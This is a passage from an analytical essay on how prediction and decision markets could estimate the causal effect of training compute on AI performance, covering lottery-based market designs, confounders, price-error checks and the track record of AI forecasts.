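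The forecasts are most sensitive to how far away a milestone is. OpenAI's projected slowdown delays the milestone for month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80%. For example, if growth halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2029 moves to 2030, but one due in 2031 moves to 2034, because more of the remaining progress happens at the slower speed. When Whitfill and colleagues allow for diminishing returns to compute, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven. Forecasters who agree that compute growth will slow could still disagree by several years if they interpret a slight bend at the top of one chart differently.

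The most serious objection is that AI systems may start doing the research. If they could improve algorithms without extra compute, and the better algorithms made them better researchers, progress could speed up while compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, since their equation has no term for research labour, human or artificial. They present the model as valid only while compute is the bottleneck, or until such a process begins.

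In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence that AI is already speeding up research. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It found that scores on the company's version of the Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, though with much uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant, and fully autonomous work still played a small part.

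If the finding is right, the pace of progress at one company nearly doubled without the faster growth in training compute that a strict reading of the proportional rule requires. There are good reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. Globaia notes that adding other companies' models lowers the acceleration to 1.4 times. It also describes a rival explanation, in which a single larger training run caused much of the jump.

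The finding also doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. METR's statement is about growth in training compute, but the model also depends on experimental compute. A laboratory with less compute could also run fewer AI assistants. A limit on compute might therefore slow AI-driven research considerably, though there is no reason to expect the exact proportion in Whitfill and colleagues' equation.

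Traders who expect AI to do more of the research will have two reasons to forecast better algorithms in scenarios with more compute. Larger training runs may produce AI that is better at research, and companies that already have such AI may earn enough to pay for larger runs. Only the first is an effect of compute, but both would make the market's implied slope steeper.

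## Designs that come closer to the causal effect of compute

If a developer chose the size of its next training run at random, traders could infer nothing about its money, staff or methods from that size. A price conditional on the size would then reflect only the effect traders expect compute to have. Few developers would set their training budget this way, so other designs fix the training recipe in advance, narrow the condition, or wait for an unplanned event that changes compute. These designs are cheaper, but they address a narrower question or leave some of the bias in place.

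### A lottery over training runs

Using a market to guide a decision also gives traders a reason to lie. Suppose a developer will make either a small or a large run, choosing the one with the higher market odds of meeting a target for performance per dollar, and the exchange cancels all bets on the other. Market prices imply a 75% chance for the large run and a 30% chance for the small one. The last trader before the decision knows that the true chances are 80% and 60%.

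Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1,000, a trader who corrects both prices expects to earn only $7, because the developer then makes the large run, whose price was already nearly right. If the trader instead pushes the large run's price down to 55% and raises the small run's to 60%, the developer makes the small run, the exchange cancels the dishonest bet on the large run, and the trader expects to earn $192. Othman and Sandholm proved that some decision markets have this weakness. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse choice.

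Yiling Chen and three co-authors published a solution in 2011. The decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen, draws one at random, and divides the payoffs by the probability of the option drawn. An option with a 5% chance therefore pays twentyfold. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, restate the argument. If φ_j is the probability of drawing compute level j, and s_j is the trader's ordinary score for changing the forecast at that level, then

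$$\text{expected payoff}=\sum_j \varphi_j\times\frac{1}{\varphi_j}\times E[s_j]=\sum_j E[s_j]$$

The probabilities cancel out, so traders do best by forecasting honestly at every level, including unlikely ones. In the example, the honest trader now expects $7 + $192 = $199 whichever run the developer makes. Pushing the forecast for the large run down to 55% would turn the $7 gain into an expected loss of $131. The developer can still give a 95% chance to the run that the final prices favour. The result assumes that traders care only about their average payoff and consider one trade at a time.

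Dividing by the probability also removes the bias from promising early results. In the last section's example, good and bad recipes were equally likely, and the developer made the larger run 80% of the time with a good recipe and 20% of the time with a bad one. The slope estimated from refunded contracts was 1.2 doublings, twice the true effect. Suppose the developer instead chooses the run by lottery, with those same odds, and reveals the odds when the bets settle. Gains and losses on the larger run are multiplied by 1.25 if the recipe was good and by five if it was bad, so the two cases carry equal weight. Relative to a small run with a bad recipe, the fair prices become 1.1 doublings for the larger run and 0.5 for the smaller, and the difference of 0.6 is the true effect.

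Somebody has to cover the large payoffs. In Wang and Pfeiffer's design, which uses ordinary contracts, a trader might pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $20 if the lottery picks a compute level it has a 5% chance of picking and the time horizon then exceeds 32 hours. The trader gets no refund if the lottery picks another level. If the trader thinks the horizon has a 60% chance of passing 32 hours at that level, the contract is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $20, or 60 cents, but it pays out only 3% of the time. Buyers can't lose more than they paid, but the sponsor could owe $200,000 on 10,000 contracts that brought in perhaps $5,000. Wang and Pfeiffer show that no deposit fixed in advance is certain to cover such losses. The sponsor can cap its loss by buying contracts from traders instead of selling to them, but the traders then need enough money to cover losses that the lottery has multiplied.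 Alternatively, outside insurers can take on the risk.

### What the lottery costs

The same idea costs less to apply to replication studies, which repeat published experiments. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe a US defence research programme that wanted confidence scores for about 3,000 social science papers but could pay for only about 100 direct replications and 150 re-analyses with other data. They propose running a market on each study, giving every study the same 5% chance of being chosen for replication, and scaling payoffs by 1/p, where p is that chance. Markets on studies that aren't chosen pay nothing. Earlier replication markets without this scaling had correctly predicted 73% of 104 results.

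A laboratory could copy this by listing 20 possible runs, such as five sizes for each of four recipes, and training one chosen at random. Traders would have a reason to forecast all 20, and the laboratory would pay for only one. But the expected cost depends heavily on the largest size. At the rent of $5 an hour used in the earlier example, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.3 million, one of 10^25 costs $23 million and one of 10^26 costs $231 million. If the laboratory chose among these three sizes with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, it would spend $17 million on average, and the 5% chance of the largest run would account for more than two thirds of that.

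Developers would lose less performance by randomly holding back a few runs they had already decided to make. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes a decision-maker would otherwise adopt. If a tenfold larger run adds 0.6 doublings of the time horizon, a 5% chance of making the smaller run instead reduces the average gain by 0.03 doublings, which shortens the time horizon by about 2%.

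In the recipe example, the contract would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, a possibility that a reader raises in a comment under Hanson's post. The developer approves half of the larger runs it considers, so a lottery that cancels 5% of approved runs cancels 2.5% of those the developer considers. The developer rejects another 50%, mostly because the tests went badly. A contract conditional on any smaller run would therefore reflect mainly bad recipes, and the implied slope would fall only from 1.2 to 1.17. If the contract counts only when the lottery cancels an approved run, the chance of a good recipe is 80% on both sides of the comparison, and the slope is 0.6. That contract has only a 2.5% chance of counting, so few people would trade it without scaled payoffs.

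The developer also has to follow the lottery's result. If traders suspect that it will go through with an expensive run only when its finances are healthy, a large run is again evidence that the developer has money. A public agency that awards compute to researchers could commit more credibly than a company, although its runs would be far smaller. A lottery over a single run also measures only the effect of compute with the methods known at the time. To include the effect of algorithms that extra experiments would discover, the developer would have to set its whole research budget by lottery and keep to the result for years.

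*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) combines the same payoff scaling with a vote, for groups whose members both forecast a decision's consequences and have preferences about it. Votes raise an option's chance of selection but never reduce another option's chance to zero. A consortium that shares a computing cluster could choose the size of its next model this way, and members who wanted a large run would gain little by exaggerating their forecasts for it.

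### Paying forecasters on a proxy

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, try to avoid using a lottery to choose between options. The decision-maker privately receives a signal about whether an option will succeed, and forecasters predict that signal instead of the outcome. Forecasters are paid based on the signal whichever option is chosen, so the decision-maker can always choose the best one. A decision-maker without a private signal can get one from an adviser in return for a share of the profit, or from two people who are rewarded when their reports agree. In simulations of the version where the decision-maker already has the signal, software agents learned to perform about as well as a statistical model with access to all their information.

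For a training run, the signal might be a developer's unpublished small-scale test. In the simulations, a signal is right two thirds of the time. A forecaster who gives a large run an 80% chance of success should give a positive test a probability of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 60%, and the developer can convert that back to 80%. But if the test is right only 60% of the time, and the forecaster knows this, the honest prediction is 56%. A developer who still assumes the test is right two thirds of the time would convert that to 68%.

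The developer therefore needs to know how well small tests predict success at each size of run, which is much of what the market was meant to reveal. The method also requires the signals to be independent given the outcome, but AI researchers who have read the same papers and run similar tests will often make the same mistakes.

### Announced runs of a fixed recipe

A research group could announce that it will train models of several sizes with the same recipe, and let people bet on the results before training starts. Renting the chips for runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP would cost roughly $260,000 in total at the rental price given earlier. The group would publish its code, its data, its rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and the text it will use to measure the final loss.

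Every run takes place, so the exchange does not need to make trades conditional or refund them. It can score forecasts at all three sizes and reward the forecasters who predicted the slope correctly.

The group can also publish each result before starting the next run. If the loss at 10^22 FLOP is 0.50 above the floor, Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents predict that the largest run's loss will be 0.35 above it, and the re-fitted exponents predict 0.33. With a floor of 1.69, the predicted losses are 2.04 and 2.02, so a contract on whether the loss falls below 2.03 would separate them. Because the gap is small, the contract's terms also have to specify how many times the group will repeat a run and whether it may restart one that goes wrong.

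If the group could cancel the largest run after disappointing small runs, the contract on the largest run becomes conditional on that run taking place, and traders will price it as if the small runs had gone well. Setting aside the money for the largest run in advance would prevent this.

Even a perfect curve from these runs would describe only small-scale experiments. The largest run uses less than a thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and a training recipe that works at 10^21 FLOP may work poorly at 10^27. An investor would still have to translate a lower loss into a longer time horizon.

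### Conditions that hold other things steady

If nobody will fix a training recipe or randomize compute, the operator can write the likely confounders into the condition. For example, a contract might count only if a named company makes the largest training run by a fixed date and algorithms have improved 2.5 to 4 times over the preceding year. Comparing forecasts across compute bands within that condition removes much of the difference in staff, data and methods.

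Each added condition makes the contract more likely to be cancelled. If the top compute band has a 20% chance, the named company has a 30% chance of making the largest run, and algorithmic progress has a 40% chance of falling in the specified range, all three conditions hold 2.4% of the time if they are independent. Traders would therefore tie up money in a bet that the exchange will almost certainly cancel. With three compute bands, four companies and three ranges of algorithmic progress, the operator would need 36 combinations before adding any performance thresholds.

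The clause on algorithms is also the hardest to settle. Whitfill and colleagues' interval for the yearly gain runs from 2-fold to 37-fold, so a published estimate could easily put a year in the wrong range, which would leave some of the confounding in place. Even with good measurement, the condition may remove part of compute's own effect. In the last section's example, extra compute made possible experiments whose discoveries added 0.3 doublings, and a contract that fixes the state of algorithms excludes that gain.

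Some conditions introduce a new bias. Suppose half of all runs have a good recipe, whatever their size, a good recipe adds one doubling, and ten times the compute adds 0.6. The company releases every large model but releases a small one only if its recipe was good. Under a contract that requires a published score, the large models then average 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 doublings and the small ones average 1.0, so the implied slope is 0.1 instead of 0.6. Almost any contract that settles on public benchmarks contains a condition like this, if only implicitly. Conditions on facts fixed before the run starts avoid the problem.

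Companies often release several sizes of a model on the same day, and a contract could pay according to the gap in time horizon between the largest and the smallest. This is a neater way to hold the developer and the date constant. Whitfill and colleagues made the same comparison retrospectively with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Such a contract would name a company, require no unusual condition, and settle often. But companies may train their small models on text that the large one generated, or on far more data relative to model size than is usual. Either would narrow the gap and understate the effect of compute.

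### Close decisions

Sometimes a decision is so close that chance more or less settles it. One proposal is for election markets to pay out only if a candidate barely wins or barely loses, since the country is probably in much the same state either way. Economists use the same reasoning when they compare people just above and just below a cutoff.

A public programme that awards chip time would suit this design better than a company's board, which makes few decisions about compute. Suppose the programme scores proposals out of 100 and gives ten times the usual compute to those above 70. Projects that scored 69 and 71 are probably about equally good. A market could forecast the average performance of the models just above and just below the cutoff, and the difference between the two forecasts would estimate the effect of the extra compute.

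If only 10 of 200 proposals score that close to the cutoff, a contract on any single proposal has a 5% chance of settling. A contract on the average of all the close proposals is much more likely to settle. The scorers must not know the cutoff, or they may raise a favourite's score from 69 to 71. The estimate applies to borderline projects at academic scale, which may gain more or less from extra compute than projects run by a strong team at a large company.

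### Supply shocks

An outside event can also change how much compute a developer has. Suppose a fault at a power substation might delay a company's new data centre. An exchange lists contracts on the compute of the company's next run and on its time horizon, each with and without the delay. With c and Y again standing for the logarithms of compute and the time horizon, the estimate is

$$\frac{E[Y\mid\text{no delay}]-E[Y\mid\text{delay}]}{E[c\mid\text{no delay}]-E[c\mid\text{delay}]}$$

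If the delay lowers expected compute from 10^27.5 to 10^27 FLOP and expected Y from 5.0 to 4.6, the result is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8 doublings per tenfold increase of compute.

This is the effect of training compute only if the delay affects performance in no other way. The same data centre might also have run experiments, and if 0.1 of the fall in Y comes from running fewer of them, the effect of the smaller run is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The company might instead wait for the data centre and do the full-sized run three months late, which would lower performance at the fixed date without making the run smaller. A delay can also be a sign of money trouble or bad management, so the terms should name a cause that the company doesn't control, such as the substation fault.

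Contracts on a model that has finished training but hasn't been released offer a partial check. A delay can't reduce the compute already used to train that model. If news of the delay lowers the model's expected score anyway, traders are probably learning something else about the company.

An export rule that stops a country's developers from buying advanced chips fails this test in more ways. It cuts the compute for experiments as well as for training. Developers may respond by working harder on efficient methods, which would make compute look less important than it is. Researchers may move abroad, and rivals may change their plans. The exporting government may also have passed the rule because the country's models were improving quickly, in which case the rule would be evidence of good performance. Traders would price all of this together. That price could be very useful to a government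 considering the rule, since it wants to know the rule's total effect, but it would be a poor estimate of training compute's effect.

To estimate the causal effect of compute, I would trust a well-documented local accident over a national policy. But accidents usually change compute only a little, and the estimate is the difference in expected Y divided by that change. If an accident lowered compute by 0.05 orders of magnitude, an error of 0.02 doublings in the difference would move the estimate by 0.4 doublings per order of magnitude.

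### Is the lottery necessary?

Hanson agrees that randomly chosen decisions give unbiased prices, but he thinks easier remedies usually work for the problem, which he calls *decision selection bias*. In his example, a board knows exactly what its company's shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Averaged over the whole range, the shares would be worth more if the board dismissed the executive. But traders price the contract for each choice by averaging over only the cases in which the board would make that choice, and those averages favour keeping the executive. Hanson built the example as a worst case, and in most of the other patterns he tried, prices favoured the better choice.

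According to *Decision Selection Bias*, conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision uses information that prices don't reflect. Hanson therefore wants decision-makers either to reveal what they know or to let informed insiders trade. He also proposes announcing the time of the decision, measuring prices over a short period just before it, and paying more for information shortly before that period starts.

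In the recipe example, the developer could publish its small-scale tests, let people trade for a day, and then decide on the size of the run without learning anything new. If the tests show that the recipe is good, the fair prices are 1.6 doublings for the larger run and 1.0 for the smaller. If they show that it is bad, the prices are 0.6 and 0. The difference is 0.6 in both cases, without a lottery. Few companies would publish such tests, though, and letting staff trade instead brings back the problem of insiders who control the outcome.

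In 2025 Dynomight argued that the bias can remain even if the market itself makes the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 for heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin whose contract has the higher price and refunds the bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders will pay more for B if they expect somebody to discover before the close which way it always lands. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and traders will get back the money they bet on B.

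Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market with play money, under a rule that the organiser would reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the company's newsletter, reports that coin B's price quickly rose to about 90%. Another user tried and failed to fix the price by creating more markets on the two coins. A price of 90% would be fair if traders saw about a 14% chance that the market would pick the wrong coin after the announcement.

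In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices are badly biased and attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price but before somebody decides. Once everyone knew coin B's nature, the closing prices pointed to the right coin. Dynomight answered with a version in which the decision can come without warning. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, settles the market on a 1, and reveals coin B's nature on a 2. Coin B's fair price is then about 74 cents, because the announcement and the decision are equally likely to come first. If the market settles before the announcement, the organiser therefore flips the worse coin.

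Hanson proposes holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option alongside the two coins. A developer could hold such a market every quarter on whether to make a large run, make a small one or wait. That would stop traders from betting on what somebody might discover later, but each quarter would need its own set of contracts.

Readers of Dynomight's essay raised a different objection. A trader can safely overpay for coin B only if other people's bets will decide whether the organiser flips it. A trader whose own purchase lifts B into first place can no longer assume that other bets reflect information about B, and will lose money if B is the worse coin. The market might therefore choose correctly even if the prices of the losing options are wrong. Dynomight agreed that the last bidder has reason to bid honestly, but only if they know they are last,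 and worried that everyone would wait until the final seconds to trade.

Dynomight also offered a proof that changing the payouts can't solve the problem as long as the exchange cancels all bets when the final price is too low. Two traders might agree about what a large run would achieve if the market approved it, but disagree about what it would achieve if the market rejected it. Their bets would have the same expected return under any payout formula of this kind, so the prices can't reflect the disagreement. The proof doesn't cover a lottery, because then a run the market rejects sometimes goes ahead anyway.

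The Manifold newsletter argues that the coin market is too artificial to discredit the whole approach, because in real decisions nobody knows the odds exactly and the truth about one option rarely comes out just before the decision. The second point is weaker for AI, since developers routinely run small tests before paying for a large run. The newsletter also describes a game of rock, paper, scissors in which a market chose Manifold's moves and beat a human opponent 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time, and the newsletter doesn't treat the result as serious evidence.

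*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* points out that in all these examples the hidden information comes from outside the market. A market that controlled a training budget could also create hidden information itself. If it approved a very large run only when traders were confident about AI, the approval would be good news about AI in general, and the price of the large run would reflect that news.

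Most of this dispute is about whether a market picks the best option. A compute–performance curve needs accurate prices for all the options, including sizes that the developer will almost certainly reject. Even the market's defenders in this exchange were least willing to defend the prices of such unlikely options. Hanson's remedies can remove the bias when a developer is undecided between two sizes. Once the developer's tests have shown it which size to choose, bets on the other size will be voided, and only a lottery that could still select that size gives traders a reason to price it carefully.

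## Checking an elicited curve before relying on it

Anyone can plot a set of conditional prices as a curve, even if most of them come from one trader who no longer follows the market. Some errors can be found by checking arithmetically whether the prices contradict each other, while others appear only when the user compares the curve with real AI systems. The arithmetic should come first because it takes almost no effort, and there is no point comparing a curve with real systems if its own prices are inconsistent.

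### Coherence

In the three-band example, the compute bands have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and the expected values of Y (the base-2 logarithm of the longest time horizon in hours) in those bands are 4, 5 and 6. As with the panel questionnaire, the probability-weighted average of these values, 4.9, must equal the forecast of Y that isn't conditional on compute.

If a panel's unconditional forecast is 5.3, at least one of its seven numbers is wrong. On an exchange, the user should record all the prices at the same moment and allow for the gap between buying and selling prices. People usually treat the midpoint of that gap as the market's probability (Asterisk, 2026), but nobody can profit by correcting a mismatch smaller than the gap.

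A failed test doesn't show which number is wrong. Suppose the weighted average is 5.0 when it should be 4.9. The top band's expectation could be 0.5 too high, which would make the slope between the end bands 0.25 too steep, or the bottom band's expectation could be 0.33 too high, which would make the slope 0.17 too shallow.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a curve is right about compute. Expectations of 4.5, 5 and 5.25 also average 4.9, with a slope of less than 0.4, and so does a flat line at 4.9. A market maker that derives every price from one distribution passes automatically, as does a panel whose survey software makes people revise inconsistent answers. The operator of a panel should keep panelists' original answers, since those show how carefully they thought about the question.

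### Sensitivity to small price errors

The next step is to change each price by an amount that traders might not bother to correct, and calculate the slope again. In the table below, the top band's price moves by two cents, and the middle band's price moves the other way so that the three still add up to $1. The joint contracts keep their original prices.

| Top band | Middle band | Expected Y in the bottom, middle and top bands | Slope between the end bands |
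|---|---|---|---|
| $0.18 | $0.52 | 4, 4.81, 6.67 | 1.33 |
| $0.20 | $0.50 | 4, 5, 6 | 1.00 |
| $0.22 | $0.48 | 4, 5.21, 5.45 | 0.73 |

All three rows pass the coherence test, but the second tenfold increase in compute adds more than twice as much as the first in the top row and only about a fifth as much in the bottom row. A two-cent difference in price could therefore lead a user who saw only one row to conclude that returns to compute are accelerating, or that they have nearly run out.

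Fitting a straight line weighted by the band probabilities helps only slightly, giving slopes from 0.76 to 1.26. If each end band's price could be off by two cents and its joint contract's price by five, the slope between the end bands could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.68. The four errors are unlikely to all be in the worst direction, so a user can instead draw random errors a few thousand times and look at the spread of slopes. The acceptable spread depends on the decision. A range of 0.73 to 1.33 is precise enough for an investor who would pay for a larger run at any slope above 0.5, but not for one who needs a slope of at least 1.

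### Discounting

Even a stable, coherent price can differ from what traders believe. Suppose a trader expects a contract to pay 60 cents in four years and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The contract is worth 0.60/1.04⁴ to that trader, or about 51 cents. If it trades at that price, anyone who reads the price as a probability will underestimate the trader's probability by about nine percentage points.

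Dividing a joint contract's price by its band contract's price cancels the discount only if both contracts pay at the same time. If the band contract pays a year earlier, one year of discount remains. The three expectations are then 3.85, 4.81 and 5.77, and the slope is 0.96 instead of 1. The discount also remains when the user reads a single price directly, and in refunded contracts that pay no interest, where it can hide most of the slope, as an earlier example showed.

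On many exchanges both sides put up money, which makes long-dated prices hard to interpret. At a price of 60 cents, the buyer deposits 60 cents and the seller deposits 40, and one of them collects the dollar four years later. To earn 4% a year on average, the buyer has to think the event is at least 70% likely, and the seller has to think it is at most 53% likely. If everyone's estimate lies between the two, nobody has a reason to trade, and the price could stay at 60 cents whether the common belief is 55% or 68%. Interest on deposits would shrink this range.

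### Risk premiums and fees

Traders may also value a dollar more in some futures than in others. Someone who expects advanced AI to make them rich will pay less for a contract that pays out in that future. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI may pay extra for the same contract, as a kind of insurance. If w is the value traders place on a dollar in a given future, dividing the two prices for band B gives

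$$\frac{E[wY\mid B]}{E[w\mid B]}$$

This equals the expected value of Y only if w is unrelated to Y within the band. If traders value a dollar less when compute is high, but the time horizon doesn't otherwise affect how much they value it, the premium cancels. The band prices would still understate the chance of high compute.

Suppose Y in the top band will be 5 or 7 with equal probability, and traders value a dollar 20% less if Y is 7. The ratio is then (5 + 0.8 × 7)/1.8, or 5.89, instead of 6. If Y in the bottom band will be 3 or 5 with equal probability, and traders value a dollar 20% less if Y is 5, the ratio there is 3.89 instead of 4. The slope is still 1 because both ratios fell by the same amount.

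The slope changes if traders are less sure about very large runs than about smaller ones. If Y in the top band will be 4 or 8, and a dollar is worth 36% less to them if Y is 8, the ratio is 5.56 and the slope drops to 0.84. If traders want insurance against AI, the slope would be too high instead. A user rarely knows which kind of trader dominates, so widening the range of slopes is safer than trying to correct the error.

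Fees can cause the largest percentage errors in the prices of cheap contracts. If trading costs two cents a contract, a price can stay two cents too high or too low because no one would profit from correcting it. That is 4% of the middle band's price but 10% of the top band's, enough to produce the errors in the table above.

### Thin trading

Most of these problems get worse when few people trade. Asterisk reports an analysis of 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, of which 5,703 had settled. Higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy in markets lasting at least 90 days, but not to a statistically significant degree in shorter ones. One possible reason is that a few people betting thousands of dollars each can produce a large volume. The number of separate traders in each compute band is therefore worth checking along with the volume.

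The same analysis found a few dozen markets on AI, with a combined volume of $25 million, and concluded that their questions were too poor to inform decisions. Its author runs a company that sells AI-generated forecasts, which compete with markets, but earlier failures of prediction markets support the concern. Kalshi's weekly contracts on COVID-19 averaged only $8,000 in volume. Shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them put the chance of more than 35,000 German cases at 3%, and cases then exceeded that number.

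### Comparing the slope with past models

After checking a curve's arithmetic, a user should compare it with data. Suppose a market expects a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro from a training run of 10^26 FLOP and 60% from a run of 10^27. In log-odds, that is a gain of 0.41 for a tenfold increase in compute, about half the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimated from models released up to early 2025. The traders could still be right, since returns to compute may have fallen. But the user should find out whether the traders have a reason to expect lower returns or haven't looked at the data.

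The data deserve more weight if compute has predicted scores well in the past. David Owen of Epoch AI ran an early test using 36 models of different sizes from 11 designs. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the models with less compute and used it to predict the scores of those with more. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports an average error of six percentage points when predicting one order of magnitude ahead. For comparison, the slope that Mertens and colleagues found would raise a score of 50% by 19 points, about three times that error. Errors were larger for predictions further ahead, and some individual tasks were far less predictable than the overall scores.

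Ruan and two co-authors showed in 2024 why compute alone predicts benchmark performance poorly across model families. They summarised each model's scores on standard benchmarks in three numbers, the first of which explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within a family, the first number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. But ten times the compute raised it by 0.52 in the Llama 2 family and by only 0.13 in the OPT family. A user who checks a market's slope against one family could therefore reach very different conclusions depending on the family they pick.

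Predicting from the three numbers instead of compute cut the typical error on two-digit multiplication from about 35 points to 10, and on questions in Persian from 14 to 6. The team also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, with good results. However, the method can't predict how a planned run will perform, because it needs benchmark scores from an existing model.

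Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested whether an analyst needs compute at all. They repeatedly fitted curves to the older part of a set of 38 models and predicted the scores of newer ones. For the best models of their time, these were the typical errors (root mean square) in percentage points:

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
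|---|---|---|
| Predict the benchmark directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Predict a general capability score first | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Predict a chatbot leaderboard rating first | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Release date did about as well as compute in the direct method and better in the other two. The comparison is rough, because only a few models count as the best of their time and some of the test periods lasted just two months. When Pimpale and colleagues tested individual measures on all the models, compute had a smaller error than release date (10.2 points versus 14.6). Even so, a forecast that uses no information about compute can be hard for a compute–performance curve to beat when compute grows steadily.

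### Tests from 2026

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) drew on far more models than earlier work. They used about 5,000 existing models and evaluated more than 2,000 others. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

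That is less precise than it sounds, since a two-point miss can mean that 4% of models beat the curve instead of 2%. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve. Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons only at compute levels that both periods covered, so the test shows that a curve can stay accurate for some months, but not whether it holds for larger runs.

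On the hardest mathematics problems, the top scores at a given amount of compute kept rising. Among newer open models, the rise came mainly at the high end of the compute range, so the curve became steeper as well as higher. A market-implied slope for mathematics that was steeper than the slope in older data might therefore have been correct.

Compute and release date are hard to separate. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) measured how much of the variation shared by benchmark scores came from a single underlying factor, using 58 models with known compute. Adjusting the scores for release date lowered that share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The paper's likely explanation is that later models are also larger, so date and compute account for the same differences.

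The most accurate predictions use information that becomes available after training has started. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that uses a model's accuracy earlier in training to predict how it will develop. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, against 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a new model's remaining scores from a few already measured. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the median error fell from 7.3 points with one known score to 2.4 with ten. Traders can use methods like these to update prices during and after a run, but an investor who has to decide the size of the run beforehand still needs a curve.

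### The record of people forecasting AI

A user should also ask how well similar forecasters have done. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned benchmark forecasts from the platform Hypermind. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best system reached 50.3%. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU the following June was also too low, at 72.5% compared with an actual best score of 86.4%.

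Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd forecast did slightly better than his.

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the answers, most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Pimpale and colleagues had published January 2026 forecasts for three of the same benchmarks, using only release dates and leaderboard ratings.

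| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security challenges) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | none | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close to the actual scores, but the forecast for Cybench was far off. Respondents did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. For example, they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for RE-Bench was too low, partly because it assumed little effort to get the best performance out of each model.

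About a third of the respondents also gave 80% intervals. The share of intervals containing the result ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. This is a small test of calibration because the survey had only seven such questions, and all the intervals for a question, more than 100 in each case, were checked against the same result.

Experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did.

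The newer expert panel forecast a score of 14% on a programming test, and GPT-5.2 scored 33%, a difference of only about three problems. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's report, the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast corresponds to about two.

### Why a good record on levels doesn't validate a slope

Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was only six points off, although their method used no information about compute. A forecaster can therefore predict scores reasonably well without a view on how compute affects them.

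The survey supports the same conclusion. After a year of results, respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later, even though the two groups had very different views of the future.

Steinhardt's MATH forecast shows how a good estimate can rest on a wrong assumption about scale. He had estimated how much each kind of improvement would contribute, including a couple of points from a larger model. The best score then rose by almost 20 points, well within his expected range, but he afterward guessed that model size had contributed about five of them, more than twice his original estimate.

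Conditional forecasts have the same problem, because an operator can score only the forecast for the compute band that occurs. A forecaster could enter nonsense for the other bands without lowering their score.

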